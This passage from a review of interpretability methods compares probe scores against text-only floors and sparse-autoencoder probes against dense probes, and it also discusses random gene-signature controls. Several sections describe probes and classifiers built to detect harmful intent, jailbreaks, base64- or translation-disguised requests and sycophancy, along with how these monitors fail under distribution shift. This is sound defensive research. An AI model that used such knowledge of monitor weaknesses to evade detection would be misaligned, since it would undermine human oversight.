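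The target has the same form as before, with 1/depth in place of the sampling variance and the biological variation in place of τ². *O* is the list of depths, and *I* contains both the depths and the counts. The true biological variation is unknown, so it was estimated from half the cells. The model, the floor and the ceiling used only the other half.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | scGPT probe | *U* |
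|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

scGPT recovers slightly more than half the gap between the floor and the ceiling on both datasets. The fraction is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57 on the 10k human data and (0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13) = 0.52 on the 20k donors data. The raw scores differ by 0.24, mostly because the floors differ.

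The ceiling in this experiment comes from 27 hand-defined features of the counts and depths, such as the variance of the counts and the share of cells in which the gene appears. On all four datasets, these features predict the target much better than scGPT's activations do. But the features had an advantage, because they include the same kind of estimate of biological variation that defines the target, and because the scGPT probe used activations compressed to only 64 numbers.

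Other audits of single-cell models have had more negative results. Garg cites work by Kedzierska, Boiarsky, Ahlmann-Eltze and their colleagues as showing that these models often fail to beat simple baselines. Kendiukhov (2026) examined the attention weights of scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer. These weights determine how the models combine information from different genes. According to Garg, the apparent biological structure in the weights added nothing beyond simple statistics about each gene. The scGPT results above are compatible with this finding because they come from a different part of the model and are compared with a weaker baseline, depth alone.

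### What a text-only floor measures

Garg also re-examined four published claims about language models, using floors computed from the text without a language model. For names, these floors use counts of character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. For statements and conversations, they also use counts of words and word pairs.

In the simulations, *O* lacked part of the input, but the n-grams of a short place name contain almost everything in the name. The floor here measures what a predictor can learn from those n-grams and the probe's training labels. The headroom above it is what the language model adds, through knowledge from its training or computation.

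The ceiling is exactly 1 for the Othello probes. For the others, it is set to 1 because nobody can calculate how well an ideal predictor would locate a place from its name. If the true ceiling is lower, a positive *U* is too low. A better text predictor would raise the floor and lower *U*, so these values are approximate.

### Maps in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through the Llama-2 language models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They took the high scores as evidence that the models represent space. Garg's floors put those scores in perspective:

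| Places | Text-only floor | Probe, 7B / 70B model | *U*, 7B / 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

The 7B and 70B models have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Spelling alone predicts a lot, partly because some names contain the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still recover most of the headroom above this baseline for the world and the United States, so those claims still hold.

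The claim about New York City does not hold up against the floor, whose confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. That range includes the larger model's score and lies above the smaller one's. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, because the largest model did relatively well here, but that model may only have made better use of borough names and street numbers. Their own check also gives the claim little support. They trained probes with one borough held out at a time, then measured the fraction of places that the probe put closer to a held-out place's true location than it put that place itself. The probes scored between 0.43 and 0.47, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

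A richer floor also makes the other maps look less impressive. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the world-places test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59, about the same as the spelling floor. Barenholtz then used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places with the same name. These matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on the year in which historical figures died. With the article vectors as *O*, each model would recover almost none of the headroom on its respective target.

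The article vectors add a great deal of world knowledge from Wikipedia to *O*. The spelling floor shows that Llama-2 encodes where many places are, but not whether it learned this as a map or as a set of associations. The article vectors make associations more plausible. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) suggests that associations might be enough because how often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between them.

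Gurnee and Tegmark had considered a similar explanation. If a model only represented which country each place is in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates and produce a good map. When they held out one country at a time from the probe's training data, the error on that country's places rose from 0.07 to about 0.16, still far better than the 0.5 of random guessing. They called this weak evidence for a spatial representation. Barenholtz finds that the language models do better than word vectors mostly because they put places in the right country, and that every representation does poorly at ordering places within a country.

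### The Othello board

In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line, so a square's colour can change long after someone played there. Garg computed a floor from who played on each square and how long ago, ignoring flips. The headroom above this floor is therefore the score gained by accounting for flips.

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
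| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

An accuracy of 0.74 is weaker evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board than it seemed. It beats the 0.46 from guessing the most common answer, but remembering who played where does better. Adding the activations to the placement features didn't improve a linear probe's accuracy either. The claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board still holds with the mine/theirs labels, which avoid the exclusive-or problem.

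These results also depend on *O*. A floor based only on the move number and the square's position has an accuracy of 0.62. With that floor, the same black/white probe would have recovered 33% of the headroom instead of −30%.

Researchers test whether the model also uses the board by changing activations and checking whether the output changes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which changing activations along the probe's directions altered the model's behaviour.

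### Truth

According to Marks and Tegmark (2023), a single direction in a language model's activations separates true statements from false ones. Garg found text-only floors near chance (0.5) within most of their datasets. But the floors were 0.97 and 0.99 within two sets of statements that compare numbers, because the wording of the numbers is enough to tell whether a statement is true. High probe scores within those two sets are therefore very little evidence that the activations carry signal beyond the text.

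Testing a probe on a different dataset is more informative, because most cues in the wording don't carry over:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text-only accuracy | Probe, 13B / 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
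| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

The transfers to translations are strong evidence that the probes detect more than wording. In the other two rows, text-only accuracy is far below chance because the cues reverse. For example, changing one word makes the true statement "Sixty is larger than fifty" false. Garg does not calculate *U* for these rows, but the raw scores are poor enough to judge without it. The claim that the probes detect more than wording holds for some transfers, mainly when the training data includes both forms of a statement.

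Later work finds similar limits. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts classified such facts almost perfectly as early as layer 4. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all of them, and only those from the middle layers worked on both. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes also transfer poorly between question-answering datasets.

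### User attributes

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. Garg's text-only floors were between 0.92 and 0.98, and each probe's accuracy was within the confidence interval of its floor.

Language models role-played the conversations after being told what kind of user to imitate, so the attribute is easy to detect in the text. Part of the cue is the style of the model playing the user. A text classifier trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones by Llama-2-Chat had an accuracy of only 0.76 to 0.90.

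The probe scores therefore can't show that Llama-2-Chat forms a picture of its user. They also can't rule this out, because a floor of 0.98 leaves almost no room for a better score. *U* is of little use here. A second set of probes, used for steering the model, had a *U* of −1.17 for education because their accuracy of 0.93 was below the floor of 0.97.

### Text-only floors in other studies

Recent probing work often includes a text baseline, usually a linear classifier on word counts that give less weight to common words (TF-IDF). In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe is 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text describes, compared with 54.6% for the word-count classifier and 10% for guessing. The probe closes 60% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, but only 20% of the gap between the word-count classifier and a perfect score.

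*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The text baselines had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, and the probes' AUCs were only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. The paper concludes that one model's activations contain some information that is not in the text. The data-processing inequality rules this out for the full text the model received. The gap shows only that some information is easier to extract from the activations than from word counts of the response.

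Simple inputs can score well even when the test material avoids obvious words. Barenholtz tested static word vectors on stories that were each written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it. The vectors still separated each emotion from the others with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88.

The strength of a text baseline also depends on how much training data it has. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic language had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe trained on many examples can therefore appear to beat a floor trained on only a few. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) avoids this by training probes and text classifiers on the same examples. It also tries four kinds of text input, including prompt length alone, and uses the best as its baseline.

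### How much weight the results can bear

Since *O* determines what *U* measures, a researcher could choose it to get a preferred result. Garg recommends fixing *O* before looking at the probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several increasingly rich versions. Sometimes the choice matters little. In a test on molecules with four versions of *O*, ranging from a list of atoms to a detailed physical description, the share recovered for one energy level only changed from 0.71 to 0.69.

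The ceiling does not limit features measured separately from *I*. In another of Garg's experiments, for example, the features were recordings from an animal's brain, while *I* was the measured state of the animal's arm and the push the arm received. A probe on the recordings could therefore in principle exceed the ceiling.

*How High Is 0.6?* is a single-author preprint, and nobody else seems to have published a reply or used *U* yet. Garg mostly relied on published probe scores for places, truth and user attributes, but reran the New York City probe for Llama-2-7B and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219. The text-only floors are the easiest part to check because anyone with the released texts, labels and data splits can recompute them without running a language model.

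## A few sparse features against a probe on all activations

Text-only baselines test whether a model's activations add predictive information beyond the text. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also need to be compared with the activations, because the SAE computes its features from them. If a linear probe on all the activations predicts a label as well as the features do, the features have not improved the prediction, although their names may still be useful.

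### What the encoder can add

A probe on SAE features, or SAE probe, gives each of its *k* features a weight:

*s* = *a*₁*f*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*f*ₖ + *c*, where *f*ᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **h** + *b*ᵢ)

Here **w**ᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature *i*. ReLU changes only negative values, so for all texts that activate the same features, the score is just a weighted sum of the activations **h**:

*s* = (sum of *a*ᵢ**w**ᵢ over the active features) · **h** + a constant

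An ordinary linear probe could learn exactly those weights. The SAE probe is more flexible only in that its weights on the activations change when a feature switches on or off, but it loses whatever the encoder discards. A linear probe also needs no dictionary, so it takes much less compute.

### Why fewer features might still help

The argument for SAE probes is that they might do better when training data is scarce or flawed. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open language model, has 4,096 activations per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Many of these may be irrelevant to a given label, and in Turgeman and Tirer's model, irrelevant numbers did far more harm with 100 labelled examples per class than with 10,000. A probe with 16 weights also has less freedom to fit wrong labels or accidental cues, so it might cope better with mislabelled data, rare classes and new kinds of text.

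Two things weaken this argument. Researchers usually train dense probes (those that use all the activations) with a penalty on large weights, which also limits memorising. They also have to choose the 16 features, usually with the same few labels. With five positive and five negative examples, a feature with random values has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly, so more than 100 out of 16,000 such features would do so by luck. Real SAE features are mostly zero, which changes the number but doesn't remove the risk of choosing features that fit by luck.

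### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes/no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether the second half of the text follows logically from the first. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google with a public set of SAEs, and read the activations at the last token.

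For the SAE probes, they ranked features by the difference between their average activation in positive and negative training examples. They kept the top 16 or 128 and fitted a logistic regression. The rivals were five methods that use the activations directly:

- logistic regression on all activations
- logistic regression on a few principal components, the combinations of activations that vary most
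- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar examples
- XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting
- a small neural network

The team tried ten settings for each method, and choosing among this many candidates by test score would overstate performance. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance moves each one's test AUC independently with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Always reporting the higher of the two scores would overstate the AUC by 0.011 on average, so adding the second method would appear to improve results even though it doesn't.

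Kantamneni and colleagues therefore choose the method before looking at the test score:

1. Train the five dense methods, pick the one with the best AUC on validation data, and record its test AUC.
2. Do the same with the SAE probes added to the candidates.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

They call this the "quiver of arrows". It measures what a practitioner gains from having SAE probes available. This differs from the conditional gain because the final classifier uses either the activations or the SAE features, never both. Features that would help when combined with the activations could still show no gain.

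With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The same test on Llama-3.1-8B also showed no significant advantage, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

The design has small biases in both directions. The team used test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of features, which favours the SAE probes. On the other hand, they entered several SAE probes at once, so one could get a lucky validation score and be chosen over a better dense method. But the SAE probes also did worse in a direct comparison that didn't involve this selection.

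### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Sparse features have the least to offer when the dataset is large and balanced, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested smaller and less balanced training sets. They tried 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, and 19 class ratios from 5% to 95% positive. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any size or ratio.

The procedure often picked SAE probes when there were very few examples, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Several methods had perfect validation scores on such small samples, and the tie-breaking rule selected the SAE probe.

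To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels. Validation scores are unreliable here because the validation labels are wrong too, so they compared logistic regression on all activations with a single SAE probe that used 128 features. The SAE probe had the higher AUC on many datasets but the lower average, and it performed poorly as the noise increased. One would expect the opposite if using few features protected the probe from bad labels.

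In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that in an earlier version of this work, SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. They had been taking the best test score for each dataset. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer tell in advance which method would be better, so the wins had probably been luck.

Newer SAEs may do better, but the improvement so far is small. On a smaller Gemma model, the team compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

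### When the test data are different

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on texts unlike those used in training. For three datasets they changed the language, and for three others they altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. Two more came from existing, harder versions of language tests. Logistic regression on all activations mostly held up better than the SAE probe.

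One of these datasets labels texts by whether they contain the phrase "living room". A single feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description was correct for English text but too broad. A probe on that feature alone was bound to fail in French, while a dense probe could use any other activations that the two languages share.

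In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with something it should refuse. The training set had 4,046 requests, and the shifted test set had 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some harmless examples contained alarming text but only asked the model to do something innocuous with it, such as put it in capital letters.

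The linear probe was close to perfect even on the shifted set. The best single SAE feature was worse, although it came close after Smith and colleagues trained the SAEs further on chatbot conversations. SAE probes with five or more features closed most of the gap. They were nearly perfect on familiar requests but transferred less well than the linear probe to new ones. The team had expected a few meaningful features to transfer better than thousands of activations.

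Part of the gap comes from information the SAE loses. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations generally did slightly worse than probes on the activations themselves.

However, the test could hardly have favoured the SAEs, because an SAE probe can at best tie with a linear probe that is almost perfect. The linear probe also benefited from the SAE. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks.

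An older result, however, favours SAE features. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise dangerous questions about biology, then tested them on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or into base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. The classifier trained on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on activations.

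Unlike the living-room feature, the features here were therefore robust to translation. One possible reason is that Bricken and colleagues trained this SAE on a mix with a very large share of biology text, which could have produced better features for the task, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used general-purpose SAEs.

### How to combine the tokens of a text

A prompt of 200 tokens has 200 activation vectors, and a probe for the whole prompt has to reduce them to one score. The simplest way is to use only the last token's vector, since the model has processed the whole prompt by then. Another is max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each vector entry across all tokens.

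Max-pooling suits SAE features. If a feature stands for "mentions a pathogen", its maximum over tokens shows whether the text mentions a pathogen anywhere. Max-pooling suits raw activations less well, because a single number in an activation vector often has no meaning alone. Suppose a text has two tokens with activation vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and the useful signal is the first number minus the second. The signal is 4 for the first token and −4 for the second, but max-pooling gives (3, 3), where it is 0.

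Bricken and colleagues found that features beat activations on their synthetic prompts only with max-pooling. On prompts written by humans, reading the last token worked better, and activations slightly outperformed features. They suggest that max-pooling may overfit to the synthetic text because it gives the classifier about 100 times more active features per prompt. They also suggest pooling with attention, which might help both kinds of classifier.

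Kantamneni and colleagues tried that. Their attention probe learns two lists of weights, **q** and **v**, and computes

score = Σₜ *α*ₜ (**x**ₜ · **v**), where *α*ₜ = exp(**x**ₜ · **q**) / Σᵤ exp(**x**ᵤ · **q**)

Here **x**ₜ is the activation vector of token *t*. Its product with **v** is an ordinary linear probe applied to that token. Its product with **q** is the token's relevance, and the exponentials turn these relevance values into weights that add up to 1. If three tokens have relevance values of 0, 0 and 3, the third gets 91% of the weight. The probe can therefore give more weight to the important part of a text and, unlike max-pooling, it keeps each activation vector intact.

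The comparison used a random sample of 60 datasets, with 128 features per SAE probe:

| SAE probes | Dense rivals | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the SAE probe uses the whole text while the baseline uses one token. More than half of the SAE probe's apparent advantage disappears when the baseline also uses the whole text. But that drop may reflect a change on only five datasets. None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 60, but they match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46.

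How much pooling matters depends on the task. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling worked only slightly better than reading the marker that ends the user's message. They think this is because the model gathers information about harmful intent at that marker.

### Using the whole dictionary

The most favourable academic result comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They sum each SAE feature's activations over all tokens of a text and record a 1 if the sum exceeds 1, and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then takes all of these values as input, 16,000 or more per text.

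They tested this on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language, with three versions of Gemma 2. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are truly positive with the share of positive texts that the classifier flags. The checklist often did better than both word counts (TF-IDF) and a probe on the activations of the last token. In one test of toxicity detection in several languages, with between 10% and 100% of the training data, the results were:

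| Classifier input | F1 |
|---|---|
| All SAE features, as a checklist | 0.85–0.90 |
| Activations of the last token | 0.80–0.85 |
| A few selected SAE features | 0.75–0.80 |

The checklist covers the whole text but the activation probe uses only one token, so this is the uneven comparison in the middle row of the previous table. An insult early in a long message may leave little trace at the end. The word-count classifier also uses the whole text, so the checklist's advantage over it must come from something else, probably features that respond to meaning rather than specific words. But without a dense probe that uses every token, we can't conclude that SAE features are better than activations.

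Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same kind of 0-or-1 features with their max-pooled probes, and the results got worse. However, they used 128 features, while Gallifant and colleagues used all of them.

Only the last row of the table concerns a handful of features, and there both studies found that a few selected SAE features did worse than the activations. The paper's other results on selected features are harder to interpret. In tests where the training data was in one language and the test data was sometimes in another, the 10 to 50 selected features fell short of the full checklist's best scores but had a higher average.

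### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it is describing its own product. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the detector only on synthetic messages, but the test included real ones.

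Goodfire read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, trained an SAE with 32,768 features on English and Japanese text, and classified each token separately. The main measure was recall, the share of personal data that the detector finds. All the probes did worse on real messages than on synthetic ones, but the SAE probe had the highest recall and its performance dropped the least. Rakuten then deployed the SAE probe.

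The uneven pooling discussed above can't explain this result, because the SAE probe and the plain activation probe both classify one token at a time. Goodfire also tested several attention probes, which came closer to the SAE probe but did not match it. This result is therefore the strongest evidence for SAE features under a real shift. However, the SAE probe used the whole dictionary, so again the result doesn't show that a few features are enough.

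Both main probes were nonlinear. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees, then kept the best for each input, which was a random forest for the SAE features and XGBoost for the activations. Trees usually split on one number at a time, which suits SAE features better than activations for the same reason that max-pooling does. Bricken and colleagues also found that decision trees worked better on features than on activations, though worse than logistic regression on either.

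The choice of classifier matters more in Goodfire's tests with wrong labels. SAE probes generally did better in these tests, even with English text. But nearly all of the tests used random forests for both inputs, and XGBoost had worked better for the activations, so the comparison may understate how well probes on the activations can perform.

DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, found as many items of personal data as the SAE probe when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted. In favor of the probe, Goodfire argues that one can add more detectors to the same activations with little extra computation.

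### Which differences could explain the disagreement

| Study | Features used | Tokens used by the SAE probe | Strongest dense rival | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 | Last, or all in one test | Best of five methods, plus attention in one test | Activations |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | All, or the end of the message | Linear probe | Activations |
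| Bricken and colleagues | All, with a penalty that favours few | Last or all | Logistic regression | Features on synthetic prompts, activations on human ones |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All | All | Probe on the last token | Features |
| Goodfire | All | Each separately | Attention probe | Features |

The results vary closely with the number of features used. Both studies that used only a small selection of features found that a probe on all activations performed better, and the clearest wins for SAE features came from using whole dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that AUC rose with the number of features on almost every dataset. This probably explains part of the disagreement between studies, and it means that the favourable studies offer little support for a classifier that a person could read at a glance.

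Pooling probably matters too, since Kantamneni and colleagues got different results when they changed it within one study. According to the October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, which covers 138 studies, pooling can't explain the whole conflict between Kantamneni and Gallifant, since both examined it. Finding the cause would require matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier as well. The survey recommends comparing SAE probes with dense probes that have the same information, and attention pooling is one way to provide it.

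The text used to train the SAE could matter too. Adding biology text improved Anthropic's classifiers on every dataset except the human-written one, and training the SAE on conversations improved DeepMind's single-feature probes. Goodfire included Japanese in its SAE training text, although Llama 3.1 does not officially support it. On synthetic test data, Goodfire's SAE probes beat the activation probes in Japanese and in mixed text, but not in English alone. Goodfire suggests that including Japanese and using a relatively small dictionary may explain why its results differ from earlier ones. It also suggests max-pooling in the earlier studies as a possible reason, but Kantamneni and colleagues used max-pooling only in their test on 60 datasets.

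Kantamneni and colleagues published their study at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, whereas the accounts from Anthropic, DeepMind and Goodfire are web posts. All five studies used language models released in 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models.

### One layer for every task

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for all 113 datasets because the dense methods did best there on average. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that this choice puts sparse probes at a disadvantage. A model may represent a concept with one or two features at one layer and spread it over many at another. A dense probe can make up for a badly chosen layer by combining many weakly related activations, which a probe with 16 features can't do.

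The choice of layer can greatly change the gap between the two methods. Suppose the best 16 features have an AUC of 0.95 at layer 12 and 0.85 at layer 20, while the dense probe has 0.96 at layer 12 and 0.97 at layer 20. A study that uses only layer 20 would report a gap of 0.12, but the gap would be 0.02 if each method used its best layer.

The commenter proposed adding every method at several layers to the quiver and letting the validation data choose. A respondent agreed in principle but doubted that this would change much. Gallifant and colleagues' results give some support to that doubt, since they tried early, middle and late layers and found the middle ones only slightly better on average. But the objection is about individual tasks, where the differences could be large even if the average difference is small.

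The methods in a comparison can also use different layers. The October 2026 survey describes a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's activations to control its output, in this case the output's language. A method that works directly on activations scored 84.5 at layer 20, and a similar method on SAE features scored 42.3 at layer 25. The layers differed because each method used its own selected setting. The survey concludes that the gap shows which complete procedure worked better, but not that the SAE features caused the difference.

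### What does a loss to a linear probe count against?

After their test, Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smaller problems with SAEs and negative results from other teams also contributed to the decision. They offered two possible explanations for the gap. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many others. Or the concept exists and the SAE failed to find it. (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which tests SAEs against random baselines, gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously.)

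Sam Marks, who co-wrote the study of truth directions described earlier, disputed that the experiment was a test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and if they don't, that is a limit of interpretability in general. He also doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method when someone uses it only to classify, so he thinks that if the probe does better, the task didn't need interpretability.

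A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a tool has a problem if it fails where a simple probe succeeds. Performance slightly worse than the probe's would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts.

Another commenter suggested that the model may have its own version of the concept, which matches most but not all of the benchmark's labels. A linear probe learns the benchmark's version because it trains on those labels. An SAE might correctly find the model's version and score lower as a result. The commenter proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Gallifant and colleagues did something similar when they predicted whether a Gemma model would answer a question correctly. SAE features generally did better than activations, but the activation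 baseline had the same weakness as in their other tests.

Marks argues convincingly that a gap between two probes can't show whether the SAE, the choice of a few features or the task is responsible. But a practitioner who wants a detector doesn't need to know the cause. Based on the evidence from Kantamneni and DeepMind, a dense probe is the better default, and using a few SAE features instead is justified only if they are easier to inspect.

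Marks would prefer a test in which someone reads the features' descriptions and removes the features that shouldn't matter, which isn't possible with unnamed activations. He and his colleagues had used this method on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features without needing examples that separate gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive.

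Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small automated version. For three of the shifted datasets, they had a language model rank the top eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for one dataset and 0.052 for another, but the procedure failed on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The descriptions were also sometimes a poor guide. In the living-room test, the feature ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts.

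## Random features, equal size and what the names explain

In the living-room test, the feature that best predicted the label on French texts was described as responding to laboratory equipment. A classifier using it would have scored well for a reason that the feature's name does not explain. Before crediting the names for a good score, researchers have to rule out three other explanations. Almost any set of the same number of features might have done as well. The chosen features might fit the available patients or texts by chance. Or the feature values might carry information that their names don't cover.

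### Random gene sets and breast cancer

Cancer research has a well-known example of the first problem. A gene expression signature is a set of genes whose activity in a tumour is supposed to reflect some biological process, such as wound healing. Many studies find a signature in cells or mice, show that it predicts survival in patients, and conclude that the process matters in human cancer. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this reasoning on 295 patients. For each signature, they reduced the activity of its genes to one number per patient, split the patients at the median and compared the survival of the two halves. Three signatures unrelated to cancer all predicted survival, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells and one for social defeat in mice.

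They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the signatures did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Larger random sets were more likely to predict survival. About 26% of single genes were significant predictors at the 5% level, compared with more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes.

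The likely reason is proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. Venet and colleagues built an index of it from the 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissue most closely tracks that of a known proliferation marker. In the tumours, 58% of all genes were correlated with this index, so a large random set almost always includes genes that track it. When they regressed the index out of the data, the signatures lost nearly all their power to predict survival. Regressing out a shuffled index made no difference, so the adjustment itself had not damaged the data.

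The published signatures predict survival, and Venet and colleagues stress that their result has no bearing on clinical usefulness. But a signature named after stem cells may predict survival because it measures cell proliferation, in which case we can learn little about stem cells from its success. Deleting the known proliferation genes doesn't solve this, because so many other genes carry the same information.

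*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues counted associations with either better or worse survival as successes, although a biological hypothesis predicts one direction, such as worse survival when the genes are active. It estimates that counting only the predicted direction would cut random successes by a factor of two, or four for some signatures. That is a fair point, but 77% of the random sets were significant in one of Venet and colleagues' tests, and a quarter of that is still 19%. The paper also objects that Venet and colleagues tried the three unrelated signatures on only one group of patients. They did repeat the comparison of the 47 published signatures on a second group, where about 30% of the signatures did better than 95% of random sets, compared with 35–40% in the first group.

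*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* repeated the test with 48,000 random sets and got similar results. It then searched the successful sets for useful genes, which makes sense if those sets succeed by measuring something real.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies a similar control to SAEs. It starts with artificial activations, for which the true features are known. Each activation vector has 100 numbers and is a sum of about 20 of 3,200 possible features, each with a random direction. The SAEs also have 3,200 features and use 20 at a time, so they could in principle find exactly the true features.

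When some true features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% in this setting and 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the failure depends on the design.

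In a language model, nobody knows the true features. The paper therefore compares ordinary SAEs with three versions that training can only partly change:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting directions. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move slightly but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions (1 means identical).
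- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, which largely determines the inputs that activate each feature. Only the activation threshold and the decoder are trained.

These are the results for one SAE design with 73,728 features, trained on the Gemma-2-2B language model:

| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
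| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
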